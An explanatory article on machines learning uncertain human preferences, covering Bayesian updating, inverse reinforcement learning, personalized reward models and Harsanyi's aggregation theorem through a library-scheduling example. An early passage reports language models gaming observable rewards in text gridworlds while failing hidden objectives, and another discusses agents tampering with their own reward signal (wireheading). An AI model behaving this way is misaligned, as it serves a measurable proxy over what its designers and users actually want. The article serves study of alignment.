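# Learned uncertainty about human preferences as a way of weighting different people's objectives

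## What does it mean for a machine to be uncertain about what people want?

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, a machine has preference uncertainty when it acts for people without a settled account of what they want. It assigns probabilities to several possible accounts and updates those probabilities as it observes people's choices. The idea goes back to economics and statistics in the 1970s, and it spread to medical decision software around 2000 and to the literature on the safety of advanced AI about a decade later. When the machine serves more than one person, the probabilities can also act as weights that determine how much each person's objective counts in its decisions.

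### From a written objective to an unknown one

Most of AI developed around a simpler approach, in which designers write down an objective, usually a quantity to maximise or minimise, and the machine looks for the actions that best serve it. This works for chess, where the rules define winning, but it works badly when nobody can write the objective out in full. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In *Provably Beneficial AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) pairs this warning with the story of King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched turn to gold was granted literally.

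Current systems still show this fault. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) rebuilt the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds, as text and scored language models on both a reward they could observe and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. In several of these worlds, frontier models with no training on the task earned high observed reward but failed the hidden objective. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successes, did not fix this in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Those models locked into a strategy that earned reward before they had found the safe one.

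If people cannot write the objective down, perhaps a machine can learn it. The 2018 post *What is ambitious value learning?* reasons that small errors in a hand-written specification can lead to bad results, whereas machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis in a vast space, given data. The machine would therefore infer what people care about from their behaviour, and pursue that. A commenter objected that many goals fit the same behaviour, so somebody must still tell the machine how to interpret it, and the post's author agreed that the method needs a good model of human mistakes. Learning therefore replaces a hand-written objective with a hand-written rule for interpreting evidence.

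Decision theorists had studied the problem of an unknown objective much earlier. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, credits the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot with the first theory of rational choice for someone whose preferences are initially uncertain, and adds that the theory received little attention afterwards.

The idea had a practical use in medicine. Tests for chromosomal abnormalities in pregnancy carry some risk of miscarriage, and the best choice for a woman depends heavily on how she weighs that risk against the birth of a child with Down's syndrome. Clinics often used one "universal" set of values for all patients, which led them to recommend testing for every woman over 35. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, thought a single set of values rarely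 suited everyone. Interviewing each patient in full was hardly better, because it took hours. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2000) reports that the decision has 108 distinct outcomes, of which 66 remain after simplification. Interviewers got through about ten an hour.

They avoided this problem by no longer seeking a complete description of the patient. The program starts from a probability distribution over what she might value, estimated from a database of earlier patients. It asks the question whose answer should improve the decision most, revises the distribution, and stops once the expected loss from acting on the current distribution falls below a set threshold. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, improved the choice of questions by planning more than one question ahead. A program that looks only one question ahead may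 never ask anything if no single answer would change its decision, even when two or three answers together would.

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) was an early statement of the idea for AI safety. Dewey argued that a reinforcement learner, which is built to maximise the reward it expects to receive, has a goal that does not match human goals, so a very capable one would often work at cross-purposes to us. Dewey proposed replacing it with a "value learner". Its designers supply a pool of candidate objectives and a rule that gives each candidate a probability based on everything the agent has seen and done. The agent then takes the action with the highest average score across the pool, weighting each candidate by its probability. Dewey claimed that the agent can learn any initially unknown objective if its designers can tell it what counts as evidence, but that is a large condition and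 most of the later difficulties come from it.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applied the same construction to agents that might tamper with their own reward signal. Its agent treats each reward it observes as evidence about the true objective. A chess program built this way may start out uncertain about which positions are good, but it has no reason to value a rigged score, which is poor evidence about the true objective.

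Uncertainty about what people want changes a machine's behaviour only while the machine can still learn more, because asking a question or waiting for a correction can then be worth more than acting at once. A machine that could learn nothing more might as well average the candidate objectives and pursue the result as one fixed objective.

Developers commonly train language models using only a single best guess about what people want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the process: annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers fit the single reward function that makes the recorded comparisons most probable. Liu and colleagues consider how to validly assess confidence in that guess a largely open problem.

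### The terms, and a library

Suppose a town library uses a program, the assistant, to plan its evenings. On Friday the library can hold either a quiet evening or a concert. The library's members are the assistant's *principals*, the people or bodies it acts for.

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number that represents how much a person wants it. When a decision is made in steps, the literature refers to a *reward* for each step. A *preference type* is one of the utility functions that the machine's model allows a person to have. The library's assistant allows for two. Type Q gives the quiet evening 1 and the concert 0. Type C gives the quiet evening 0 and the concert 2. Real models allow for far more. Chajewska and Koller divide a population into several types whose members are similar but not identical, and the program has to work out from the data which type each person belongs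 to.

A person's preferences determine a utility function except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary. In the usual way of measuring utility, an interviewer offers the patient a choice between some outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The interviewer varies *p* until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens at *p* = 0.7, the outcome has utility 0.7, but only because the interviewer has set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. Any other two numbers would do, provided the best outcome gets the higher one. If *u* represents someone's preferences, so does *a·u* + *b* for every positive *a* and every *b*. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise measure the same temperatures with different zero points and units.

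Type C's 0 and 2 therefore describe the same preferences as 0 and 1, or as 10 and 50. The 2 has meaning only in comparison with type Q's 1, and that comparison implies that a C gains twice as much from the concert as a Q gains from the quiet evening. Nothing in either person's preferences establishes that. Boutilier noted in a footnote that averaging over possible utility functions makes sense only under certain "calibration assumptions", and suggested that readers worried about this think of the numbers as money. A year later, Boutilier (2003) addressed the problem more seriously, noting that decisions made by averaging over utility functions can change depending on exactly how each function is written.

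The assistant cannot see a member's type. It starts with a *prior*, the probability it assigns to each type before seeing a piece of evidence, and uses Bayes' rule to update this to a *posterior*, the probabilities after seeing that evidence. The rule raises the probability of whichever types made the observed choice more likely. To apply it, the assistant needs a *choice model*, an assumed link between what people want and what they do. Without one, it could not learn anything about a member's type from her visit to a concert.

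The most common choice model is the Boltzmann model, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, write as

P(choice *c*) ∝ exp(*β* · expected utility of *c*).

People pick better options more often, though not always. The *consistency parameter* *β* measures how reliably they do so. When *β* is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds depend only on *β* and the difference between the two utilities. The predictions stay the same if we add 10 to both utilities, or if we double both and halve *β*, so the zero point and unit of utility are still arbitrary.

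Researchers disagree about whether people have utility functions for a machine to be uncertain about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people err in systematic ways, which a model of random slips does not capture, and that some of their values may not trade off on a single scale. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) starts from the fact that people, institutions and machines are often unsure of their own values, and proves that under broad conditions an agent gains, in expectation, by pausing to refine them before it acts. A library member who has never been to a concert may be unsure in this way, and the assistant's 60% would then describe something she has not yet made up her mind about. These objections are stronger when the machine has a wider remit, because a utility function for everything a person cares about is a much bolder assumption than one for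 a single kind of choice. Two numbers per member may be an adequate simplification for choosing a Friday evening's event, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves leave room for learned rewards in narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values against each other.

### One person or a crowd

Suppose that the assistant's records say "60% Q, 40% C". This can mean two quite different things.

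The 60% may represent ignorance about one person. A single member, Ada, has booked Friday for herself, and the assistant does not know whether she is a Q or a C. Only one of the two utility functions describes her, so good evidence will push the 60% towards 0 or 100.

It may also describe the make-up of a crowd. The library has a hundred members, sixty of them Q and forty C. The assistant already knows which is which, so asking more questions will not change the figures. If all hundred share one hall on one night, the assistant must act against the known wishes of some of them. It is then taking a side in a conflict, whereas a bad choice for Ada is a wrong guess about what she wants.

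In both cases, the assistant can multiply type Q's utilities by 0.6 and type C's by 0.4, add them up, and pick the evening with the higher total. The calculation is the same whether 0.6 is a degree of confidence or a share of the membership, but an argument that justifies using it as one does not automatically justify using it as the other.

Economists who estimate tastes from choices distinguish differences between people's tastes from uncertainty about one person's tastes. Train (2003), in *Individual-Level Parameters*, studies anglers choosing among fishing sites, some of which have campgrounds. The estimated value of a campground varies across anglers along a bell curve with mean 0.116 and standard deviation 1.655, which implies that 47% of them dislike campgrounds and 53% like them. Train then asks where in this distribution one particular angler lies. The population figures give only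 a 53% chance that this angler likes campgrounds, and only the angler's own choices can improve that estimate.

If Ada is a random member of a library where 60% of members are type Q, then 60% is the right prior for her being type Q. Chajewska and colleagues use their database of earlier patients in this way. We can't infer the makeup of the membership from our uncertainty about Ada, since 60% confidence about her implies nothing about the other ninety-nine members. Often the assistant is uncertain about both, knowing neither Ada's type nor whether the membership splits 60–40 or 40–60. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) works in this setting, where human types come from an unknown population and the system has to infer a new person's reward function from a handful of choices.

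Liu and colleagues note that the standard model for training on human feedback treats all annotators as sharing one set of underlying preferences. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) likens this to assuming a single user with the average preferences of the population, and shows how it limits the share of users a system can satisfy. Let *z* be the probability that a given user prefers the first of two responses, and E the average over users. A system that gives everyone the same response can satisfy at most max(E *z*, 1 − E *z*) of them. One that knows each user's preferences can reach E max(*z*, 1 − *z*), which is never less. In the library, if members come on separate evenings and always prefer what their type predicts, the first figure is 60% and the second 100%. If they share an evening, the advantage disappears, because the assistant must make one choice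 for everyone even though it knows whom that choice will disappoint.

In either case, the figures start from a prior, which can fail in three ways. First, it can be wrong, as when the assistant starts from 60% Q in a town where nearly everyone wants the concert. Second, the machine and the person may not share it, which is a risk in the two-player models known as assistance games. For example, if Ada thinks the assistant already assumes she wants the concert, she sees no need to show that she does. Third, the people served may disagree with each other, so that no single prior represents them all, as when one member expects the concert to be very good and another expects it to be terrible.

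## How does a machine compute a posterior over preferences from behaviour?

Suppose Ada is new to the library, so the assistant starts from an even prior, with probability 0.5 that she is type Q and 0.5 that she is type C. Offered the two evenings, she picks the quiet one. With *β* = 1, the Boltzmann model gives that choice these probabilities:

P(quiet | Q) = e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73

P(quiet | C) = e⁰ / (e⁰ + e²) = 0.12.

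Bayes' rule multiplies each figure by its prior and divides by the total:

P(Q | quiet) = (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.86.

A second quiet choice would raise the probability of Q to 0.97. If Ada had picked the concert first, the probability would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.23, a smaller change than the rise from 0.5 to 0.86. A quiet choice is stronger evidence because type C's numbers are larger. With the same *β* for everyone, a C has more at stake and so makes fewer slips, picking the quiet evening only 12% of the time, while a Q picks the concert 27% of the time.

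Rewriting type C's utilities as 0 and 1 would not change what a C prefers, but it would lower the posterior after one quiet choice from 0.86 to 0.73. Once *β* is fixed, the scale of the utilities is therefore an assumption about how reliably people of that type choose. The value of *β* matters just as much. At *β* = 0.1 the same quiet choice moves the assistant only from 0.50 to 0.54, and at *β* = 5 it leaves the assistant practically certain. The right value cannot be inferred from one choice, so somebody has to supply it, and a wrong value makes the assistant overconfident or slow to learn.

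### From one choice to a course of action

People often act in sequences, where each step makes sense only if we know where it leads. We can infer little about what a driver wants from a left turn until we know which roads lie beyond it. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour of this kind. Its first algorithms returned one reward function. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) proposed computing a probability distribution over reward functions instead, because behaviour is usually consistent with more than one. In their example, an expert keeps choosing to return to one state, from which the next step leads at random to the same state or to either of two others. A high reward in any of the three would explain the behaviour.

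Their machine is given the possible states, the available actions and where each action is likely to lead, but not the reward in each state. The calculation has the same three parts as Ada's.

The prior assigns a probability to every possible reward function. If the designers know nothing about the rewards, they can treat all values within some range as equally likely. If they expect most states not to matter, they can use a distribution that peaks at zero. For tasks with a goal, they can use one that favours very low and very high rewards, since a few states will be worth a lot and the rest almost nothing. Ramachandran and Amir also tried a prior tailored to computer adventure games, in which similar situations tend to have related rewards. They recovered the rewards significantly better with this prior than with the general-purpose ones.

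For the likelihood, let *W*(*s*, *a*, *R*) be the total reward the expert can expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally from then on, if the reward function is *R*. Later rewards count for somewhat less than earlier ones. The choice model is then the Boltzmann model with *W* in place of utility:

P(*a* | *s*, *R*) ∝ exp(*β* · *W*(*s*, *a*, *R*)).

This assumes that the expert is pursuing the reward, not exploring, and that the expert's way of choosing stays the same over time. Each choice is then separate evidence about *R*, so the machine multiplies the probabilities of all the choices it has seen, then multiplies the result by the prior to get the posterior, up to a constant.

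The Boltzmann model divides by a sum over all the actions the expert could have taken, and that sum depends on *R*. Ramachandran and Amir simplify their formula for the posterior by treating the sum as a constant. Doing the same in the library example would mean comparing e¹ with e⁰, which puts Ada's probability of being a Q at 0.73 instead of the 0.86 given by the full calculation.

In the library, the assistant can do the calculation by hand because it has only two candidates. A problem with a thousand states has a thousand unknown rewards, so each candidate is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Bayes' rule divides by a total over all these points, and no practical formula gives that total. Checking even one candidate takes a lot of computation, because the machine has to work out the best behaviour under it before calculating how probable the expert's choices were.

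Ramachandran and Amir therefore estimate the posterior by sampling. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through the space of reward functions. At each step it proposes a neighbouring reward function and compares its posterior probability with that of the current one. If the neighbour is more probable, the walk moves there. Otherwise, it moves there with a probability equal to the neighbour's posterior probability divided by the current one's. Over a long run, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability. The algorithm uses only ratios of probabilities, so the intractable total cancels out. PolicyWalk also saves computation by keeping the best behaviour from the previous step and revising it only when the new reward function makes some other action better.

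Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated experts who were good but imperfect. Some had stopped learning just short of the optimum, and others looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The average of the sampled reward functions came much closer to the true rewards than the earlier algorithm's answer. They also proved that, when the expert's behaviour is optimal and fully known, the earlier algorithm amounts to picking the most probable reward function under one particular prior. That function is a poor summary of a posterior with several separate peaks. Because the experts were simulated, the tests show that the computation works when the choice model is roughly right, but not whether that model is right for people.

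### Learning about everyone at once

The even prior for Ada was a guess, and the share of each type among the other members would be a better one. The assistant needs to know the members' types to estimate those shares, but it also needs the shares to judge the types. A *hierarchical model* estimates both together. Its upper level is the population distribution, which serves as the prior for each person's posterior at the lower level.

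The simplest hierarchical model is a mixture model, in which everyone belongs to one of a fixed number of types. The standard way to fit one is expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. Suppose a hundred members have each made one choice, and fifty chose the quiet evening and fifty the concert. The assistant first guesses that half the members are Qs. In the expectation step, it computes each member's posterior, which is 0.86 for those who chose the quiet evening and 0.23 for those who chose the concert. In the maximisation step, it sets the share of Qs to the average of these posteriors, 0.55. It then repeats both steps with 0.55 as the prior and gets 0.58. The share eventually settles at 0.62.

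The estimated share of Qs is above one half, even though the choices split evenly, because Qs choose the concert against their preference more often than Cs choose the quiet evening against theirs. Sixty-two Qs and thirty-eight Cs would make about fifty quiet choices. Different assumptions about how reliably each type chooses would lead to a different estimate from the same records.

This example took the two types' utilities as known. If they are unknown, the maximisation step must also refit each type's utility function, weighting each person's choices by the probability that she belongs to that type. The assistant then needs several choices from each person and a record of who made them, which pooled anonymous answers do not provide. Each round makes the recorded choices at least as probable as before, but the procedure can get stuck at a local optimum. Somebody also has to choose the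 number of types.

People may also differ in how carefully they choose. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each annotator a separate *β*, and others that let *β* vary by subject, because someone can be reliable on one kind of question and careless on another. They think the harder problem is deciding whether to estimate an average utility function, one for each subgroup, one for each person, or some robust combination.

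A hierarchical model pulls its estimate for a person with little data towards the population, an effect called *shrinkage*. In a town where 95% of members are Qs, the assistant gives a new member, Ben, a 0.95 probability of being a Q before he has chosen anything, although he is in fact a C. One trip to a concert lowers this to 0.85, a second to 0.64 and a third to 0.35. With an even prior, the first concert would have made C the more likely type.

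The assistant is right to be cautious on average, since most people in this town who pick one concert are Qs making an unusual choice. But this caution means that people like Ben, whose tastes are rare, must give more evidence before the assistant serves them well.

When tastes vary along a bell curve, as in Train's study of anglers, and each observation measures a person's taste with some random error, the pull has a simple formula:

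estimate = *w* × (the person's own average) + (1 − *w*) × (the population average), where *w* = *nτ*² / (*nτ*² + *σ*²).

Here *n* is the number of observations of that person, *τ*² is the variance of tastes across people, and *σ*² is the variance of the error in one observation. If *σ*² is four times *τ*², a single observation gets a weight of 0.2, and sixteen observations together get 0.8. If people's tastes hardly differ, *τ*² is close to zero and everyone's estimate stays near the population average, even after many observations.

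### Letting a neural network do the inference

A fixed list of types suits a library with two kinds of evening, but it works less well for a language model, whose users can differ in their preferences about tone, length, politics and much else. Running a random walk for every new user would also be slow. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) addressed both problems by training a neural network to produce an approximate posterior directly.

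In place of a type, each user has a *latent variable* *z*, a short list of numbers that nobody observes and that summarises whatever makes this user's preferences distinctive. A network called the encoder reads a few comparisons the user has made and outputs a bell-curve distribution over *z*. A second network, the reward model, takes a response together with a value of *z* and outputs a reward. The two networks learn together, by maximising

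E[log P(the user's choice | *z*)] − KL(encoder's distribution ‖ prior).

The first term, averaged over values of *z* drawn from the encoder's distribution, is higher when *z* helps to predict the user's choices. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a prior that all users share. Training therefore favours moving away from the prior only when the user's answers improve the predictions enough to outweigh the added divergence. This is again shrinkage, in a form that a network can learn. Training still requires several answers from the same person.

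Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards had very different scales for different values of *z*, because comparisons don't determine the scale. They replaced each reward with the probability that the user would prefer that outcome to others in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1. They also used the encoder's uncertainty to choose which questions to ask. In simulated tasks, questions chosen to reveal the most about *z* needed half as many answers as random questions to reach the same performance.

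Poddar and colleagues first tested the method in simulated worlds, such as a maze in which different users want the agent to reach different goals. A standard reward model averaged the users' preferences, and the agent headed for a goal that nobody wanted. With the encoder, the agent did about as well as one told each user's goal. For language models, they simulated users with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses scored on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. One user always preferred the more helpful response and another the more honest one. With GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, a single reward function predicted 50% of their choices and the new method predicted 75%. With four users, the figures were 53% and 61%.

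The method made these gains in tests where users differed sharply. Poddar and colleagues had removed the comparisons on which all users agreed, so a single reward function could hardly do better than chance with two users. The users also answered from a fixed set of survey questions. The method still outperformed a single reward function when the researchers flipped a quarter of those answers at random, but not when they flipped half, which left the answers with no information. They named the lack of large, realistic datasets of diverse opinions as a key limitation.

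*In-context reward adaptation*, from 2026, drops the explicit latent variable. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, takes a new person's past choices as part of its input and predicts the next one without retraining. It outputs a single prediction, so the machine has no distribution over preference types to use as weights.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proves that this can fail. For some people, the predictions stay wrong however many choices the network is given. The network averages a person's choices and uses a fixed linear rule to infer her underlying preferences from that average, but the true relationship between the two is curved. The proof covers a single layer of a simplified transformer, although the introduction describes the failure as a limit on what any expressive transformer can do with yes-or-no comparisons. Liu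 and colleagues review results in which ordinary statistical estimates from such comparisons converge on the true parameters, if the Bradley-Terry model holds. The comparisons therefore contain the necessary information, and the failure comes from how this network processes them.

The remedy in the 2026 study is to record how long people take to decide. In a standard psychological model, people accumulate evidence for one option or the other until they reach a threshold, so a quick decision signals a strong preference. In that model, the difference between the two utilities equals the average choice (with each choice counted as +1 or −1) divided by twice the average response time. In simulations with people unlike those in the training data, adding response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 69% to 88%. For people like those in the training data, accuracy fell from 93% to 91%.

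The study also used records of 42 real people choosing between gambles over snacks. After sixteen example choices from participants outside the training set, the network's accuracy was 63% without response times and 71% with them. But the network already had each participant's own ratings of the snacks, so it did not have to learn from the choices which foods they liked. The approach may also be hard to use in practice because response times are difficult to measure reliably.

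### How well this works now

A posterior is useful as a source of weights only if it is well calibrated, meaning that claims it gives a 70% probability are true about 70% of the time. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of attaching uncertainty to the reward models that developers use to train language models. Two train several versions of all or part of the model and treat disagreement among the versions as uncertainty. Another runs one model many times, switching off random parts of it each time. The last, a Bayesian linear layer, is the closest to Ramachandran and Amir's approach. It places a prior on the parameters of the model's final layer and approximates the posterior with a bell curve centred on their most probable values.

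The researchers tuned each method on about 62,000 comparisons, trained on two further datasets as a check, and tested everything on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. They scored a method higher for being confident when it was right and lower for being confident when it was wrong. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but one of the ensembles beat it on one dataset. Model size, and whether the model had already been trained to predict preferences, mattered more than the choice of method. In the two models whose calibration the researchers examined most closely, predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than ten percentage points on average. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

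These figures are encouraging, but only about how well a machine has learned one shared reward function. *RewardUQ* assumes that such a function exists and treats all disagreement between annotators as random noise. A model that gives a response a 60% chance of being preferred can be perfectly calibrated when 60% of people always prefer it and 40% never do. Good calibration on this test therefore doesn't show whether the machine has learned what any particular person wants. *RewardUQ* also did not test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better-behaved language models after training.

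*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) looked directly for individual differences by splitting each user's reward function into a shared part and a personal deviation from it. The researchers penalised large deviations, which pulls each user's estimate towards the population. Setting all the deviations to zero leaves a single reward function for everyone, so they could measure how much the personal part contributed. The method gives a best estimate for each user, not a posterior, but both approaches raise the question of whether someone's past choices help to predict her next ones.

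The experiments used two datasets of real people comparing chatbot responses. Community Alignment, a study with participants in five countries, supplied 200 English-language users with a median of 225 comparisons each. The 1,029 users from PRISM, which covers 75 countries, made far fewer comparisons per person. On Community Alignment, the new method predicted about 67% of held-out choices, three percentage points better than the reward model it started from. All of that gain came from the shared part, since removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result held when the researchers dropped the penalty on deviations, and also when they kept only the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons.

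The personal term didn't help with new users either. For sixty people the model had never seen, the shared reward function alone was right 66.6% of the time. Adding a personal term learned from five of a person's comparisons lowered accuracy to 65.4%, and with fifty comparisons it was 66.1%. With little data, the personal term was mostly fitting noise.

To check whether the method could detect individual preferences at all, Eldagla and colleagues invented sixty users with known and often opposed tastes. They also altered the PRISM data so that two groups of users had opposite preferences. The method found the differences in both cases. The table shows these results alongside those of Poddar and colleagues with GPT-2.

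| Data | Source of the differences between users | One reward function for all | With personal terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, two users (Poddar and colleagues) | Built in by the researchers | 50% | 75% |
| UltraFeedback, four users (Poddar and colleagues) | Built in by the researchers | 53% | 61% |
| Sixty invented users (Eldagla and colleagues) | Built in by the researchers | 52% | 91% |
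| PRISM with two opposed groups added (Eldagla and colleagues) | Built in by the researchers | 57% | 88% |
| Community Alignment, new users after fifty comparisons (Eldagla and colleagues) | Real people | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The contrast is a reason to doubt that methods that succeed with simulated users will also succeed with real ones. Eldagla and colleagues also found a fault in the published code of LoRe, an earlier method for personalising reward models. The code formatted rejected responses differently from chosen ones, so a model could identify the chosen response from stray brackets and quotation marks. Correcting this lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%.

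People may still want different things from a chatbot. The model receives each response only as a summary produced by an existing reward model, which its developers had trained to predict preferences in general. That summary may leave out the features on which people differ. The test with altered PRISM data can't rule this out, because the researchers added the differences directly to the summaries, where the method had access to them. The personal terms were also linear, so they could miss that someone likes long answers about history but short ones about cooking. Even among the invented users, the method matched only about half more closely to their own tastes than to someone else's. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that the data may contain weaker or differently encoded preferences.

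Lack of data is a plausible explanation for PRISM, but less so for Community Alignment, where many users made hundreds of comparisons. The shared reward function still gets about a third of choices wrong there. Some of those errors must come from people choosing carelessly or having no real preference between two similar responses, and others may come from stable tastes that the model cannot represent. Asking the same people the same questions some weeks later would help distinguish these causes. Someone who disagrees with the majority and gives the same answer twice probably has a preference that a better model could learn.

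## How does a posterior turn into weights on objectives?

Suppose the library's records again give a 60% chance of type Q and a 40% chance of type C. With *u*₁ for type Q's utility function and *u*₂ for type C's, the assistant can score each evening *a* by its expected utility:

expected utility of *a* = P(Q) · *u*₁(*a*) + P(C) · *u*₂(*a*).

The quiet evening gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 and the concert gets 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the assistant holds the concert.

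Someone balancing the interests of two groups might use a weighted sum, *w*₁ · *u*₁(*a*) + *w*₂ · *u*₂(*a*). If the weights equal the probabilities, this is the same formula as expected utility. A posterior can therefore serve as a set of weights, and every update changes how much each objective counts. If the 60% describes Ada and she picks a quiet evening, then with *β* = 1 the probability that she is a Q rises to 0.90. The quiet evening's score rises to 0.90 and the concert's drops to 0.20. The assistant switches from the concert to the quiet evening once the probability of Q passes two-thirds.

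Ramachandran and Amir proved that the same holds for whole courses of action. For any fixed policy, the total reward depends linearly on the reward in each state, so averaging the totals over many reward functions gives the same answer as computing one total from the average reward function. The best policy under a posterior is therefore the best policy for its mean. The machine doesn't have to plan separately for thousands of candidate reward functions, but its choice ignores everything in the posterior except the mean. If neither can learn more, a machine that is certain a concert is worth 0.8 will make the same choices as one whose posterior is split between 0 and 2 with a mean of 0.8.

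### Harsanyi's theorem

Another argument for weighted sums, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, does not depend on anyone's type being uncertain. Suppose that the principals and the machine all rank risky prospects by expected utility and agree on how likely each outcome is. Suppose also that whenever every principal thinks one prospect is at least as good as another, the machine does too. Harsanyi's theorem is that the machine's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the principals' utility functions, plus a constant that never affects a choice. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) gives the formal statement, in which no weight can be negative. If the machine only has to be indifferent whenever every principal is, negative weights are possible.

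Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, offer a proof that needs little more than a coin toss. Take two members, Ada and Ben, and measure each one's utility from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. Let *W*(*a*, *b*) be the machine's utility when Ada gets something worth *a* to her and Ben gets something worth *b* to him. Now compare two gambles on a fair coin:

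- On heads, Ada gets *a* and Ben gets *b*. On tails, both get their worst outcome.
- On heads, Ada gets *a* and Ben gets his worst outcome. On tails, Ada gets her worst outcome and Ben gets *b*.

Ada has an even chance of *a* in both gambles, and Ben has an even chance of *b*. Neither of them minds which gamble the machine takes, so the machine must be indifferent too:

½*W*(*a*, *b*) + ½*W*(0, 0) = ½*W*(*a*, 0) + ½*W*(0, *b*).

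If we set *W*(0, 0) to zero, then *W*(*a*, *b*) = *W*(*a*, 0) + *W*(0, *b*), which means the machine simply adds Ada's part to Ben's. On this 0-to-1 scale, something worth *a* to Ada is as good for her as getting her best outcome with probability *a* and her worst otherwise. If Ben gets his worst outcome either way, he has no stake in the comparison and the machine must agree with Ada. So *W*(*a*, 0) = *a* · *W*(1, 0), and likewise for Ben, which gives

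*W*(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *W*(1, 0) + *b* · *W*(0, 1).

The weights are *W*(1, 0) and *W*(0, 1). The first is the value the machine places on Ada getting her best outcome while Ben gets his worst, and the second is the value it places on the reverse. The premises don't determine either number, since a machine that gives Ada a weight of 0.99 and Ben 0.01 satisfies all of them.

The weights may not be unique. According to *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018), they are unique if, for each person, there is some pair of lotteries that only that person cares about. Sixty identical Qs sharing one hall do not meet this condition, since giving all their weight to one of them would lead to the same decisions. The same work reports the economist Amartya Sen's objection that the weights cannot be determined independently of the utility functions. Doubling Ben's utilities and halving his weight changes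 no decision, so "Ben counts for 0.4" has no meaning unless Ada's and Ben's utilities are on a common scale. The weights also depend on the premise that people agree on probabilities, since Danan and colleagues note that when people act on their own beliefs, this kind of aggregation is generally impossible unless those beliefs coincide.

When the assistant is uncertain about Ada alone, Bayes' rule sets the weights. For a crowd, Harsanyi's theorem gives only the form of the objective, and somebody has to choose the weights. Weighting by population share counts every member equally. Harsanyi defended equal weights with a second argument, about an impartial observer who has an equal chance of taking any member's place. In the library, that observer has a 60% chance of becoming a Q, so maximising the observer's expected utility gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The argument treats a crowd as if it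 were one uncertain person. But the observer's uncertainty is assumed for the sake of fairness, and no evidence could reduce it.

### One uncertain person or a mixed crowd

The difference between uncertainty about Ada and a divided membership starts to matter when the assistant can ask a question before it acts. Suppose asking lowers utility by 0.1 and always gets a true answer. If the booking is Ada's alone, the assistant will hold a quiet evening if she is a Q and a concert if she is a C. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, or 1.3 after subtracting 0.1 for the question, compared with 0.8 for holding the concert without asking. If the hundred members share the hall and the assistant already knows the split, no answer could change its choice. The concert still gives an average utility of 0.8, and asking would reduce that to 0.7.

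In Ada's case, the answer is worth 0.6, the lower of the two evenings' scores. If asking lowers the score by 0.1, it is still worthwhile whenever the probability that she is a Q lies between 10% and 95%. The range is lopsided because a mistake about a C loses twice as much as a mistake about a Q. Even an unreliable answer helps. If the assistant can only watch Ada make one choice, with *β* = 1, it can still expect a score of about 1.04 after subtracting the 0.1.

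Asking questions can also help when the assistant doesn't know the make-up of a crowd. If the crowd is equally likely to be 40% Q or 80% Q, the assistant's best estimate of the share is again 60%. Counting the members would raise the expected average from 0.8 to 1.0, because the assistant would hold a quiet evening if the share turned out to be 80%. After the count, further questions about types would not raise the average.

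With enough evidence, the weights should therefore settle on a single type for Ada, but on the true shares for the membership. Suppose the assistant confuses the two cases, recording one choice from each of the hundred members but updating as if one person had made them all. With *β* = 1, sixty Qs and forty Cs would make about 49 quiet choices and 51 concert choices. Each quiet choice multiplies the odds of Q by about 6, while each concert choice divides them by only about 3.3. After a hundred choices, the odds are more than a trillion to one in favour of Q, and the forty Cs no longer have any influence on the objective. The assistant then holds a quiet evening every Friday, which gives an average of 0.6, when the concert would have given 0.8. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences between annotators when training on human feedback can similarly bias the learned reward and produce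 a system that serves its intended population badly.

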